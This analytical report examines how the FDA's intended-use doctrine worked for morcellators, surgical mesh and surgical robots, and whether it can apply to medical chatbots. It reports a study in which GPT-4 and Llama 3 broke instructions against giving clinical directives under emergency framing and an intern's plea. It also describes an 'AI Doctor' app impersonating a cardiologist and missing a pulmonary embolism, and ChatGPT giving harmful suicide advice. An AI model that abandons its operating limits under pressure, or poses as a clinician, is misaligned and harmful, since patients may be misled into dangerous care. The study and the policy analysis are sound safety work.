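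The FDA received the first reports of morcellators spreading cancer in December 2013. In April 2014, after reviewing the literature, it estimated that about 1 in 350 women who had surgery for fibroids had an unsuspected sarcoma. That is about 29 in 10,000 women, rather than between 1 and 10. This is the probability that a woman has the cancer, so the probability that she has it and a morcellator makes it worse must be lower.

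Nobody had reported the problem in more than 20 years. Staff at two hospitals and a physicians' group told the GAO that doctors would probably not have considered the spread of an unsuspected cancer reportable, because the device had cut and extracted tissue as intended. Its purpose was defined so narrowly that a serious harm did not look like a device problem. Even by September 2016, hospitals and similar facilities had submitted less than 2% of the FDA's 285 reports.

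The FDA left power morcellators on the market but discouraged their use for fibroids. In November 2014, it went further, warning against that use for most women and recommending a boxed warning, which all the manufacturers concerned adopted. In a study the GAO cites, the share of minimally invasive hysterectomies done with one fell from 13.5% to under 3%.

Some gynaecologists thought the FDA had overreacted. One professional society criticised its literature search and put the risk of hidden sarcoma at between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 2,000. Two societies warned that more women would have open abdominal surgery, which has a slower recovery and a higher death rate. But the study that recorded the fall in morcellation found no increase in complications from abdominal hysterectomy. Later evidence also supports the FDA's estimate. The FDA (2017) reviewed 23 newer studies and put the prevalence of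 hidden sarcoma between 1 in 225 and 1 in 580, with rates approaching 2–3% in women over 60.

The evidence that morcellation shortens lives is weaker. The 12 studies that compared women who had morcellation with women who did not were all retrospective, and many were small. Several found earlier recurrence or death after morcellation, but one found the same three-year survival in both groups.

The FDA (2020) has since narrowed the acceptable use, recommending morcellation for these operations only inside a containment system. The FDA's *Laparoscopic Power Morcellators* advises against morcellation for women over 50 with fibroids, but adds that the benefits may still outweigh the risks for some patients, including some younger women who want to preserve their fertility. The evidence that containment systems protect patients is limited. When the FDA authorised the first one in 2016, it required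 the manufacturer to warn that the system had not been clinically proven to reduce the risk of spreading cancer.

### Surgical mesh

Surgeons have repaired abdominal hernias with mesh since the 1950s. According to the FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011), gynaecologists began using hernia mesh in the 1970s to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder bulge into the vagina, inserting it through the abdomen. In the 1990s they began inserting it through the vagina to treat prolapse and stress incontinence, and they cut the mesh to shape themselves.

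Manufacturers followed the surgeons by developing mesh for these operations, and the FDA cleared the first product for incontinence in 1996 and the first for prolapse in 2002. According to RAPS (2016), the news service of a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA based the 2002 clearance on similarity to hernia mesh. Kits with insertion tools came next, and *Vaginal Mesh for Prolapse* traces their clearance to incontinence slings and hernia mesh. The FDA mainly assessed whether the mesh was strong enough and whether the body would tolerate it, typically without relying on clinical data.

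Under the factors in the FDA's 1998 guidance, prolapse repair looks much more like a new use than fibroid removal does. The mesh stays in the body and is itself the treatment. Success means relief from the symptoms of prolapse, which a hernia study does not measure. Mesh in the vaginal wall can also wear through into the vagina, a risk hernia patients do not face.

By 2010 about 300,000 American women a year were having surgery for prolapse. Based on manufacturers' estimates, surgeons inserted mesh through the vagina in roughly 75,000 of these operations. In 2008 the FDA described serious complications from the mesh as rare, but it withdrew that description in 2011. Across 110 studies with 11,785 women, about 10% had mesh erosion within a year, and more than half of those with erosion from non-absorbable synthetic mesh needed surgery to remove the mesh. The FDA also found no conclusive evidence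 that women did better after a repair with mesh than after one without it.

Surgical mesh had a different record in each operation. The median erosion rate was 4% within 23 months for abdominal prolapse repair, and the rate was about 2% at one year for incontinence slings. These figures come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is rough, but a single judgment about "surgical mesh" seems unlikely to have been right for all three operations.

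The regulatory response took years, according to the FDA's chronology. In 2012 the FDA began ordering manufacturers to study their products. In 2016 it moved transvaginal prolapse mesh into the highest risk class, which requires premarket approval. In February 2019 an advisory panel recommended that the mesh be required to work better than repair with the patient's own tissue at 36 months, and be comparably safe. In April 2019 the FDA found that the remaining manufacturers had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and ordered them to stop selling the mesh.

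Final results from those manufacturers' studies, released in 2021 and 2022, showed similar effectiveness and safety after 36 months in women treated with and without mesh. The FDA nevertheless maintained that the balance of benefit and risk was unfavourable, because mesh can cause additional harms such as erosion. The FDA has the stronger argument, because a permanent implant with risks of its own needs some advantage to justify it, though a surgeon could fairly object that two equally good operations give patients a choice.

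### Surgical robots in mastectomy

The FDA had cleared surgical robots, whose arms surgeons control from a console, for various operations, including hysterectomy. It then learned from the scientific literature that surgeons were also using them for mastectomy, which it had not authorised. In February 2019 the FDA warned doctors and patients about the lack of evidence for this use. The warning, which Fitzgerald quotes in *FDA Warns of Use of Robotic-Assisted Technology for Mastectomy*, referred to "limited, preliminary evidence" that robotic surgery for breast or cervical cancer might reduce long-term survival.

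The main problem with robotic mastectomy was missing evidence, whereas mesh had caused documented injuries. A surgeon using a robot may remove a breast neatly through a small incision and still leave more cancer behind than open surgery would, and it can take years of follow-up to find out. The FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) repeated that nobody had established safety and effectiveness for this use. The FDA had also heard allegations that researchers were running mastectomy studies without the oversight it requires for significant-risk studies.

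In December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci SP robot for nipple-sparing mastectomy, in which the surgeon removes the breast tissue but keeps the nipple. Intuitive had made no technical changes to the robot. The new use appears as one added sentence in the intended-use statement, which Innolitics' *da Vinci SP Surgical System (SP1098)* (2025) reproduces.

The American Society of Breast Surgeons (2026) reported that a randomised trial comparing this robot with open surgery stopped enrolling women before reaching its planned number when the clearance came. Researchers will follow those already enrolled for the full five years. In February 2026, a *Citizen Petition* (2026) asked the FDA to restore the robot's earlier warnings and to rescind or amend the clearance until long-term data show that the robot is no worse than existing surgery at controlling cancer.

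Much of this disagreement is about whether the robot is a tool or a treatment. The added sentence names a procedure but contains no claim about cancer. If the robot is a tool, like a scalpel, its manufacturer has to show that surgeons can perform the procedure safely with it. The petitioners want evidence about cancer because most patients have little reason to value a well-performed mastectomy if the cancer is more likely to return.

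### The dispute over off-label use

American law regulates what companies sell and claim, but leaves doctors free to use a legally marketed device for any condition in their own patients. FDA Law Blog defends this division, arguing that the medical profession must play a significant role in deciding how doctors use devices.

The history of mesh is good evidence for that view. Gynaecologists who treated prolapse by implanting hernia mesh through the abdomen were working off-label, and their operation is now an accepted and effective treatment. Surgeons also improvised the first slings for incontinence, and in 2011 a panel considered the safety and effectiveness of the standard type well established for up to a year. If the law had confined surgeons to the label, both operations would have had to wait for a manufacturer willing to pay for trials, which manufacturers have little reason to do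 when the patients are few or a competitor could sell the same material.

But surgeons came to transvaginal prolapse repair in the same way and for similar reasons. They had seen promising results with slings and extended the technique. A surgeon in the 1990s could hardly have known which of these extensions would turn out well, and it took controlled comparisons to find out.

Clinical experience is poor at revealing rare or delayed harm. If 1 in 350 women who have surgery for fibroids has a hidden sarcoma, a surgeon who operates on 50 a year would encounter one about every seven years, and might never connect the cancer's return with the morcellator. Informed consent does not solve this, because patients can weigh only the risks their doctors know about. Before 2014, some women agreed to morcellation after being told that the risk of hidden cancer was 1 in 10,000.

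The same difficulty affects Intuitive's response to the 2021 warning. RAPS reported that the company said surgeons and patients should discuss the risks and benefits of all the options. The company also acknowledged that the FDA had not evaluated surgical robots on cancer outcomes such as survival and recurrence. The discussion Intuitive recommended would therefore have lacked some of the information that matters most to a patient with cancer.

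What manufacturers owe is a separate dispute. If knowing about off-label use were enough to create a new intended use, a company would have a reason not to find out how doctors use its products, and might stop supplying doctors whose patients benefit. But since the 2021 amendment, a company can profit from a use it knows to be common without paying for a trial. The FDA can still rely on a product's design or the way a company distributes it, and can sometimes order studies after a product is on sale, as it did with mesh. Smith and Price call the line between regulating manufacturers and regulating medical practice "contestable", and these cases do not make it obvious where to draw it.

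### What the boundary achieves when practice crosses it

An intended-use boundary does not reliably control what surgeons do. After the FDA's 2011 warning, the share of prolapse operations that used mesh fell only from 30% to 23% in two years. The boundary has more effect on manufacturers, because it determines what they may claim and what they have to prove.

Intuitive needed a new clearance to add mastectomy to its robot's label, although the robot was unchanged and some surgeons were already using robots for the operation. Without that clearance, it could not lawfully promote the robot for mastectomy. The FDA notes in its 1998 guidance that manufacturers and doctors also want established uses on the label for reasons of liability and reimbursement, which gives them some incentive to seek authorisation even when doctors are free to use the device that way without it.

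A bounded intended use also lets a regulator act against one use at a time. The FDA ended sales of mesh for transvaginal prolapse repair, but FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh Implants* still lists abdominal prolapse repair and incontinence slings among the uses of mesh. If the FDA could have judged only the material, it would have had to remove the useful products as well or leave the harmful one on sale.

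Most importantly, the boundary of the intended use affects whether a device can be sold when the evidence is inconclusive. While the FDA treated prolapse repair as similar to older uses, mesh stayed on sale until someone could show that it did harm. Once the FDA required premarket approval for that use, manufacturers had to show that mesh was safe and effective, and results no better than ordinary surgery were not enough. Manufacturers have to prove more when the use is defined more precisely. The manufacturer of a morcellator for cutting tissue in "general surgery" had to prove very little about women with fibroids.

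## Attempts to fix an intended use for medical language models

Morcellator manufacturers had to name a medical use for their devices, even one as broad as "general surgery". The developer of a general-purpose chatbot does not have to name one, although many people ask chatbots about their health. Regulators and researchers are trying to work out whether a language model can have a medical use definite enough to assess.

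### How a chatbot stays outside device law

In the EU and the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, not merely because it can do these things. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, explains that a language model can fall outside device regulation if its developer did not design it for medical purposes or intend it to replace clinical judgment. A developer can therefore offer its chatbot as a general assistant, state that it does not give medical advice, and let people ask it anything.

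A model offered for general health information may still have to comply with data protection and consumer law, as Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. But its developer does not have to show a device regulator that its benefits to patients outweigh its risks.

The gap between the stated purpose and the actual use is large. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The FDA could in principle disregard a disclaimer and infer a medical purpose from other evidence. The 2021 amendment to its rule on intended use does not obviously protect the developer of an unauthorised chatbot that patients consult directly. In practice, commercial chatbots do not currently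 fall under the FDA's purview, as MedTech Dive reported in September 2026.

A disclaimer is much less useful to a company that also claims a medical purpose. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, a phone app with an estimated 5 million downloads. The app opens with a notice that it is no substitute for professional medical advice. It then offers a chatbot called "AI Doctor", which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and introduces itself as a cardiologist or another specialist.

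The reviewers posed as patients in three conversations, and two physicians judged the answers. In one conversation, a reviewer reported chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight. The chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. It did not mention a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal. Freyer and colleagues conclude that the app's claimed purpose makes it a medical device, although no regulator had approved it. A general-purpose chatbot that gave the same answer to the same symptoms would probably not have counted as a medical device.

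American states and courts have started to act where the FDA has not. Steptoe reports that Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and Rhode Island followed in June 2026. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists. These measures can stop particular kinds of conduct, but they do not require anyone to weigh a chatbot's benefits to patients against its risks.

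### The FDA's position in 2026

Clinical decision support software helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. Although this purpose is medical, American law excludes some of this software from device regulation. The FDA updated its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. According to an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment instead of replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the update could lead to wider use of language models in radiology.

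The FDA has also loosened some restrictions on which digital tools qualify for its wellness product exemption. Companies were already offering generative AI outside FDA review. MedTech Dive gives the example of Dexcom, which in 2024 added a feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that analyses users' data and makes personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

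It is not entirely clear whether the FDA has authorised a language-model device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 AI devices authorised so far was "generative AI-enabled". But the company UpDoc describes its diabetes app, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". Both statements can be true if the spokesperson counted only devices in which generative AI performs the regulated function, since in UpDoc's app a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose and the language model handles the conversation.

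The FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and mental health devices that use generative AI in November 2025. Many companies expected draft guidance to follow, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Instead, the agency released a discussion paper in August 2026, which is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The discussion paper does not address whether the FDA already has the legal powers to adopt its ideas, or which software functions count as devices.

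*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. The second measures how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Lenz compares the first scale with probability in ISO 14971, because errors are more likely to cause harm when nobody is checking the output, and the second with severity.

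The comparison is only partly right because, in the notation of ISO 14971, independence mainly affects P2, the probability that a wrong output leads to harm. It has little effect on P1, the probability that the output is wrong, which depends on what people ask. The scale is also hard to apply to a conversation. A chatbot might start with general information about chest pain and, ten messages later, tell the user which drug to take.

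Since nobody can test every possible question and answer, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. A manufacturer would test the device's clinical knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety on standard benchmarks. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device alongside normal care without letting it affect patients. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards.

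Lenz objects that the paper does not explain how manufacturers should set the design requirements from which they derive their acceptance criteria. This omission is serious because, although a medical licence is broad, a doctor who lacks the expertise for a case is expected to recognise this and refer the patient. A good average benchmark score does not show that a chatbot will do the same. Lenz also doubts that the FDA will readily accept monitoring in place of earlier evidence, because it has been reluctant to do so even where its guidance allows this.

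### Telling a model to stay within its limits

The simplest way to limit a language model to a particular use is to instruct it to stay within that use. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested how well this works with two models available in May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.

The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. It could support a health professional's judgment with information and recommendations, but not replace or direct it. The researchers also told each model that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break the rules, especially in a time-critical emergency.

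They then made three requests in each of five settings. The model first had to advise on preventive care for a hypothetical patient. Next it faced an emergency: cardiac arrest in cardiology, sepsis in family medicine, anaphylaxis in immunology, acute stroke in neurology, or an opioid overdose in psychiatry. Finally, the user pleaded for help as "just an intern" who did not know what to do. The researchers ran every scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request. The number that amounted to device-like advice was:

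| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Emergency | 25 of 25 (100%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Plea from an intern | 20 of 25 (80%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

The intern's plea was meant to get the models to break the rules, but both models broke them more often in the emergency, without the plea. In four of the preventive care responses, Llama 3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. A separate filter on the output seems to have caused this, and such a filter may be a better safeguard than the instruction.

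Weissman and colleagues describe all the models' suggestions as clinically appropriate, and many were. A chatbot that recommends naloxone for an opioid overdose has broken its instructions but may save a life. However, the paper also lists "give aspirin" as Llama 3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin is not a standard emergency treatment for anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

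The researchers tried only one prompt in a small experiment, and both models are now far behind the best available, so the percentages are not a guide to how current models behave. But a manufacturer relying on an instruction to limit its device's use would need evidence that the instruction works, and this study is evidence that such an instruction can fail completely in the situations that matter most.

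The paper suggests that developers could find better technical means of keeping a model within an approved use, or that regulators could authorise "generalized" decision support that is not tied to specific uses. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to assess the safety and effectiveness of a system with such a broad use. The FDA's idea of testing a device's competence is a possible answer, though the agency would still tailor the evidence to the device's intended use and risk.

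### Forward-walking and backward-walking risk management

In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue that the problem is more fundamental than keeping a model within its intended use. They call the usual procedure under the EU's Medical Device Regulation "forward-walking" because it starts from a stated intended use and every later step relies on that statement, so any error or omission in it carries through the rest of the analysis.

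One example is a language model that helps general practitioners detect lung cancer. The doctor uploads a chest X-ray and the patient's records, and asks the model for possible diagnoses. The manufacturer intends the tool to support referrals for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. It does not intend the tool for emergency care or to replace the doctor's decisions about what to do next.

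One doctor asks the model to look for signs of lung cancer, and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, a pocket of infection. The model answers both, so the second doctor is now using it as a general tool for diagnosing lung disease, a use the manufacturer never assessed. The doctor is using the same product in the same mode and may not notice that the use has changed. The wording of the question can also steer the model towards what the doctor already suspects, particularly if the notes leave out something important.

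Suppose the manufacturer discovers that the model sometimes adds symptoms that are not in a patient's notes. For example, it lists signs of pneumonia and then diagnoses empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. The manufacturer may not be able to estimate how often this will happen, because the rate varies with the question and the notes. It could judge the risk by severity alone, but a false symptom might have no effect on the patient or might delay cancer treatment. The tool will look unacceptable for any purpose if the manufacturer assumes the worst case, but assuming a mild one may cause it to overlook a serious danger.

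Further training helps only to some extent. Human reviewers can teach a model to avoid obviously false statements, but the model may describe pneumonia accurately when the patient does not have it. Training the model on more cases of empyema may improve its answers about empyema, which lies outside the intended use, without stopping it from inventing symptoms.

Monitoring a language model differs from monitoring a pump because a model that invents a symptom may be working as it normally does, whereas a broken pump has a fault the manufacturer can investigate. Onitiu and colleagues also argue that the model may learn to recognise new conditions or serve new groups of patients after release, which could require a new assessment. This is somewhat overstated, because a model normally adapts to what a user writes within a conversation without its weights changing. The concern still applies when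 the supplier of the underlying model updates it, or when doctors discover abilities that the manufacturer never tested.

The paper's alternative is "backward-walking". The manufacturer may start with a rough idea of the intended use, but it then investigates what the model can do and what users are likely to do with it. It works out which questions the model can answer, how users need to phrase them, and where the answers would meet a clinical need. For each task, it records which risks it can reduce and why the residual risk is tolerable. Finally, it plans how to detect new uses and errors after release, for instance by automatically checking the model's statements against reliable sources.

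In the lung cancer example, the manufacturer might find that the model is good at judging whether an X-ray justifies a referral when the notes are complete, but often invents symptoms when a doctor asks an open-ended question about chest disease. The manufacturer could then design the tool to accept only referral questions and refuse incomplete notes. It could estimate the remaining risk of invented symptoms more easily because it would know much more about the questions and the patients.

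Backward-walking is a sensible way to find a defensible intended use, but it does not remove the need for one. Onitiu and colleagues say that it complements the existing procedure, and they apply it only to models developed or adapted for medicine. The manufacturer of such a model can narrow it until the residual risk is justifiable. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could investigate its capabilities in the same way, but would find thousands of uses and no particular reason to settle on one.

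The approach also depends on information that the manufacturer may not have. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model needs to know how that company trained and tested it. The FDA has raised the possibility of letting model developers voluntarily submit a confidential file that device manufacturers could refer to in their own applications. ISO's guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning, TS 24971-2, excludes language models and generative AI.

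### Are language models really different?

In their reply to Onitiu and colleagues, Smith and Price doubt that language models need a radically new approach, because regulators have long experience with off-label use. They accept that language models have a wider range of possible uses than most devices, and that open-ended conversation makes it harder to separate what a model can do from what its maker intends.

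Smith and Price object mainly on practical grounds. A manufacturer that works backward has to predict how people will use the model, but data, clinical practice and users all vary and change. Smith and Price see no principled way to separate the uses a manufacturer could reasonably foresee from those that will actually occur. Trying to cover all these uses before release could make the rules "unworkable". Manufacturers would also gain more influence over regulation, because they would decide which uses deserved attention.

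A manufacturer can test the likely uses of a language model even though, as Smith and Price point out, it cannot foresee all of them. It is easy to predict, for example, that a doctor will ask a lung cancer tool about an abscess. Past experience with off-label use is also less reassuring than they suggest. Transvaginal mesh and power morcellators were on the market for years before regulators understood the harm. And a doctor can take a language model beyond its intended use without deciding to, just by rephrasing a question, unlike a surgeon who puts hernia mesh to a new use.

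Smith and Price would rely more on monitoring after release. They argue that much of this work will fall to health systems, because hospitals see how their staff use a tool and what happens to the patients. But Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that some provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

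The developer can test a model on thousands of cases and knows when it has changed, but may never learn what happened to a patient. A large hospital can find out, but a small practice may not have the staff to do so. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres examine AI tools closely, and that vendors should ensure their products keep working well but do not always do so. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how to divide the work of monitoring but does not propose an answer. Assigning that work to either hospitals or developers does not help someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for advice at home, because no hospital is monitoring the conversation and the developer has not accepted the responsibilities of a device manufacturer.

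### Limiting what the software can do

UpDoc's manufacturer instead kept the language model out of the medical decision. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits the app to prescription use by adults with type 2 diabetes. A health professional chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates the dose from the professional's plan.

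Patients can phrase a question to UpDoc in any number of ways, but the dose must come from the plan. This makes the main risk similar to that of an older device, and the FDA cleared the app by comparing it with an existing insulin-dosing system. UpDoc may add new insulin types, languages and ways of entering data without a new application, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

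The conversation still carries some risk because the app could, for example, mishear a glucose reading and correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. UpDoc tested whether patients and professionals could use the app safely, but the FDA's summary lists no clinical study and gives no error rate for the conversation. Even so, the manufacturer can define these errors and test for them, which is much easier than testing every medical question a patient might ask.

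A manufacturer can also start from a broadly trained model and restrict its output. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared software derived from such a model for detecting and locating lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other chest abnormalities. The developer can compare the software's findings with radiologists' findings. The lung cancer tool that Onitiu and colleagues imagine would be harder to assess because doctors can ask it for almost any diagnosis.

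A regulator could also let an AI system make more of the decision itself, but only for one condition. In a hypothetical pilot, a system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

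The short list limits the harm a wrong decision can do by excluding oral drugs such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The physician reviews can reveal common mistakes but are likely to miss rare ones. If the system made a dangerous error in one patient out of 2,000, there would be a 78% chance that none of the first 500 patients was affected. The reviews are therefore a reasonable basis for relaxing supervision of mild skin treatments, but they would be a weak one if the system could prescribe any drug.

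These restrictions apply only to the finished product. Covington notes that under the FDA's discussion paper, the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. A language model that can only explain a doctor's insulin plan in one app may be able to recommend a dose in another.

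## Whether the device argument holds when uses are open-ended

UpDoc's manufacturer can argue that its app's benefits outweigh its risks because the app does one medical task for one group of patients. The developer of a general-purpose model would need the same argument to work for every task anyone might give the model. The argument has five premises, which usually hold for a device, at least roughly:

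1. The assessor knows what people will use the product for, and how often.
2. The benefit is specific enough to compare with the harm.
3. The people who bear the risk are mostly the people who benefit, and they consent to it.
4. The assessor can estimate the probability of harm from evidence.
5. The assessor can judge all the risks together.

For a general-purpose model, the argument works tolerably well for common uses with moderate harms, but badly for rare and severe harms, especially those to people who never use the model.

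### Adding up the uses

If all five premises held, an assessor could calculate the net benefit of a product:

Net benefit = Σ n × (b − p × s)

Σ means the sum over all uses. For each use, *n* is the number of people, *b* is the average benefit per person, *p* is the probability of harm per person, and *s* is the severity of that harm in the same units as *b*.

FDA reviewers weigh their factors by judgment, not with this formula, but the formula shows where each premise matters. The assessor cannot fill in *n* without knowing the uses, *b* and *s* without a common unit, or *p* without evidence. The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses, so a positive result is a good reason to accept a product only if the same people gain and lose, or if it does not matter who they are.

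Consider an invented device that 1,000 people use as intended and 200 people use in another way:

| Use | People | Average benefit | Probability of harm | Severity | Gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1,000 | 0.12 | 2% | 1 | 120 | 20 | +100 |
| Unintended | 200 | 0.10 | 25% | 1 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| Total | 1,200 | | | | 140 | 70 | +70 |

The unintended use does more harm than good, and it lowers the total from +100 to +70. Anyone who looked only at the total would still accept the device. The total also depends on how many people use the device in each way. If the unintended use spread to more than 667 people, the total would become negative, even though neither use had become more dangerous.

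Device regulators can avoid this problem by judging each use separately, as the FDA did when it ended sales of mesh for one operation and left it on sale for others. A developer often cannot separate a model's uses this way, because the skill that helps a programmer find a security flaw also helps a criminal. This is the best argument for judging a model by all its uses together. If the good and bad uses are inseparable, the only choice is to accept all of them or have no product.

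Usually there are other choices, though. A positive total shows that a product is better than no product, but a safer version might be better still. Suppose a redesign would prevent the unintended use but also make the device unsuitable for some of the intended patients. The redesign would be worthwhile as long as it excluded fewer than 300 of the 1,000.

### Whether usage data can replace a stated use

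The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. There is also no standard way to record which other products depend on a model, so its developer may not know where it is running.

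A developer could reasonably reply that it does not need a list because it can observe what people do. In one respect, developers are better placed than device manufacturers. The FDA learned about robotic mastectomies from the scientific literature, whereas a company that runs a chatbot has a record of the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have published anonymised statistics on how people use their models.

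So far these statistics are high-level, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes disclosure overall as limited. The paper distinguishes data on where and how firms deploy a model, on how people use the resulting applications, and on what happens as a result. An assessor can use a count of conversations about medication to estimate how common that use is, but not how many people took the wrong dose.

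Developers could publish much more, but their reviews could still miss rare uses. Suppose that one conversation in 10 million gives someone serious help with a violent crime. A random sample of a million conversations would have a 90% chance of containing no such case, yet a billion conversations a year would include about 100.

The developer could instead scan every conversation automatically. But if the scanner flagged only one innocent conversation in 1,000, it would produce about a million false alarms a year alongside those 100 real cases. Investigating the most suspicious flagged conversations is well worth doing, but it would still not give the developer a reliable count.

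Some harms also build up over many conversations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The teenager's conversations with ChatGPT contained harmful advice and instructions, and the model mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats over several months. Statistics that classify each conversation separately could easily miss this pattern.

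Usage data are also missing when people run a downloaded model on their own computers, and data on an old model may not predict what people will do with a more capable one. Usage data are still a good way to estimate *n* for common uses of a hosted model, and probably better than a manufacturer's guess about its customers. Unlike a manufacturer's stated use, though, they don't commit the developer to anything.

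### Comparing benefits with harms

The Maestro implant offered weight loss and carried a risk of surgical complications. These differ in kind, but both affect the same patient, and researchers could ask patients how much risk they would accept for a given amount of weight loss. The benefits of a general-purpose model include faster programming, cheaper translation and help with research, while its harms include fraud, stolen data and possibly deaths. Its developer also usually makes no specific claim about benefits that anyone could test the way the FDA tested the claims for Maestro.

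*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. Such analysis does not account well for effects on public goods or for harms that nobody can quantify. Discrimination is a difficult case because it violates people's rights, and it is not obvious that any amount of time saved for others makes up for that.

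Regulators sometimes have to compare very different outcomes anyway. Opioids can relieve severe pain, but they can also cause addiction and fatal overdoses. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine, considered how the FDA should regulate these drugs. In *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), the committee encouraged the FDA to explore a common measure of benefits and harms, such as the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less.

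Suppose, with invented figures, that an opioid improves the quality of life of 10,000 patients by 0.1 for a year, a gain of 1,000 quality-adjusted life years. It also causes 20 deaths, each taking away 40 years of healthy life, a loss of 800. The drug appears to do more good than harm. But if the pain relief is worth only 0.07, the gain falls to 700, which is less than the loss. A common unit makes the comparison possible, but a small disagreement about the value of pain relief can still reverse the result.

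The committee acknowledged that no calculation could replace the FDA's judgment in every case. It argued that regulators need not ignore an important benefit or risk because it is hard to quantify, and that the FDA should act on its best estimates while better data became available. This advice is sensible for AI models too, but comparing their benefits and risks is harder because quality-adjusted life years measure health. An assessor would also have to decide how many hours of saved office work are worth a year of someone's life.

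A rough comparison of benefits and harms is enough when one is much larger than the other. For example, a filter that stops a model from giving detailed instructions for making nerve gas and rarely interferes with anything else is clearly worthwhile, even without an exact way to weigh benefits against harms. Developers can therefore still make this comparison for many individual safeguards. Making it for the whole model is much harder, because the uncertainty about every benefit and every harm affects the answer.

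### Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

A patient who chooses an implant accepts a risk of injury in the hope of getting better. When criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients who miss treatment may never have used the model, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk.

Sven Ove Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004) distinguishes two ways to weigh risks against benefits. Under collectivist weighing, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits to everyone outweigh the total risks. Individualist weighing is much stricter, because the risk to each person must be outweighed by benefits to that same person. Conventional risk analysis uses collectivist weighing as standard, while practices that come from clinical medicine, such as the ethical review of trials, use individualist weighing. Hansson suggests that this difference arose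 from tradition and social relations, not from explicit arguments about which method is right.

A developer that says its model's benefits outweigh its risks may therefore sound as if it is applying the standard a doctor uses to treat a patient, when it is adding up gains and losses across different people.

Suppose that 10 million people use a model and each gains $100 a year, for a total of $1 billion. Criminals use the same model to steal $1,000 each from 100,000 people, chosen at random from a population of 100 million. The losses total $100 million, so the release easily passes the collectivist test. Each person's expected loss is $1. The users are better off, but the other 90 million people bear the same risk and may get nothing in return. On the individualist test, the release is unacceptable unless they too receive something worth more than $1.

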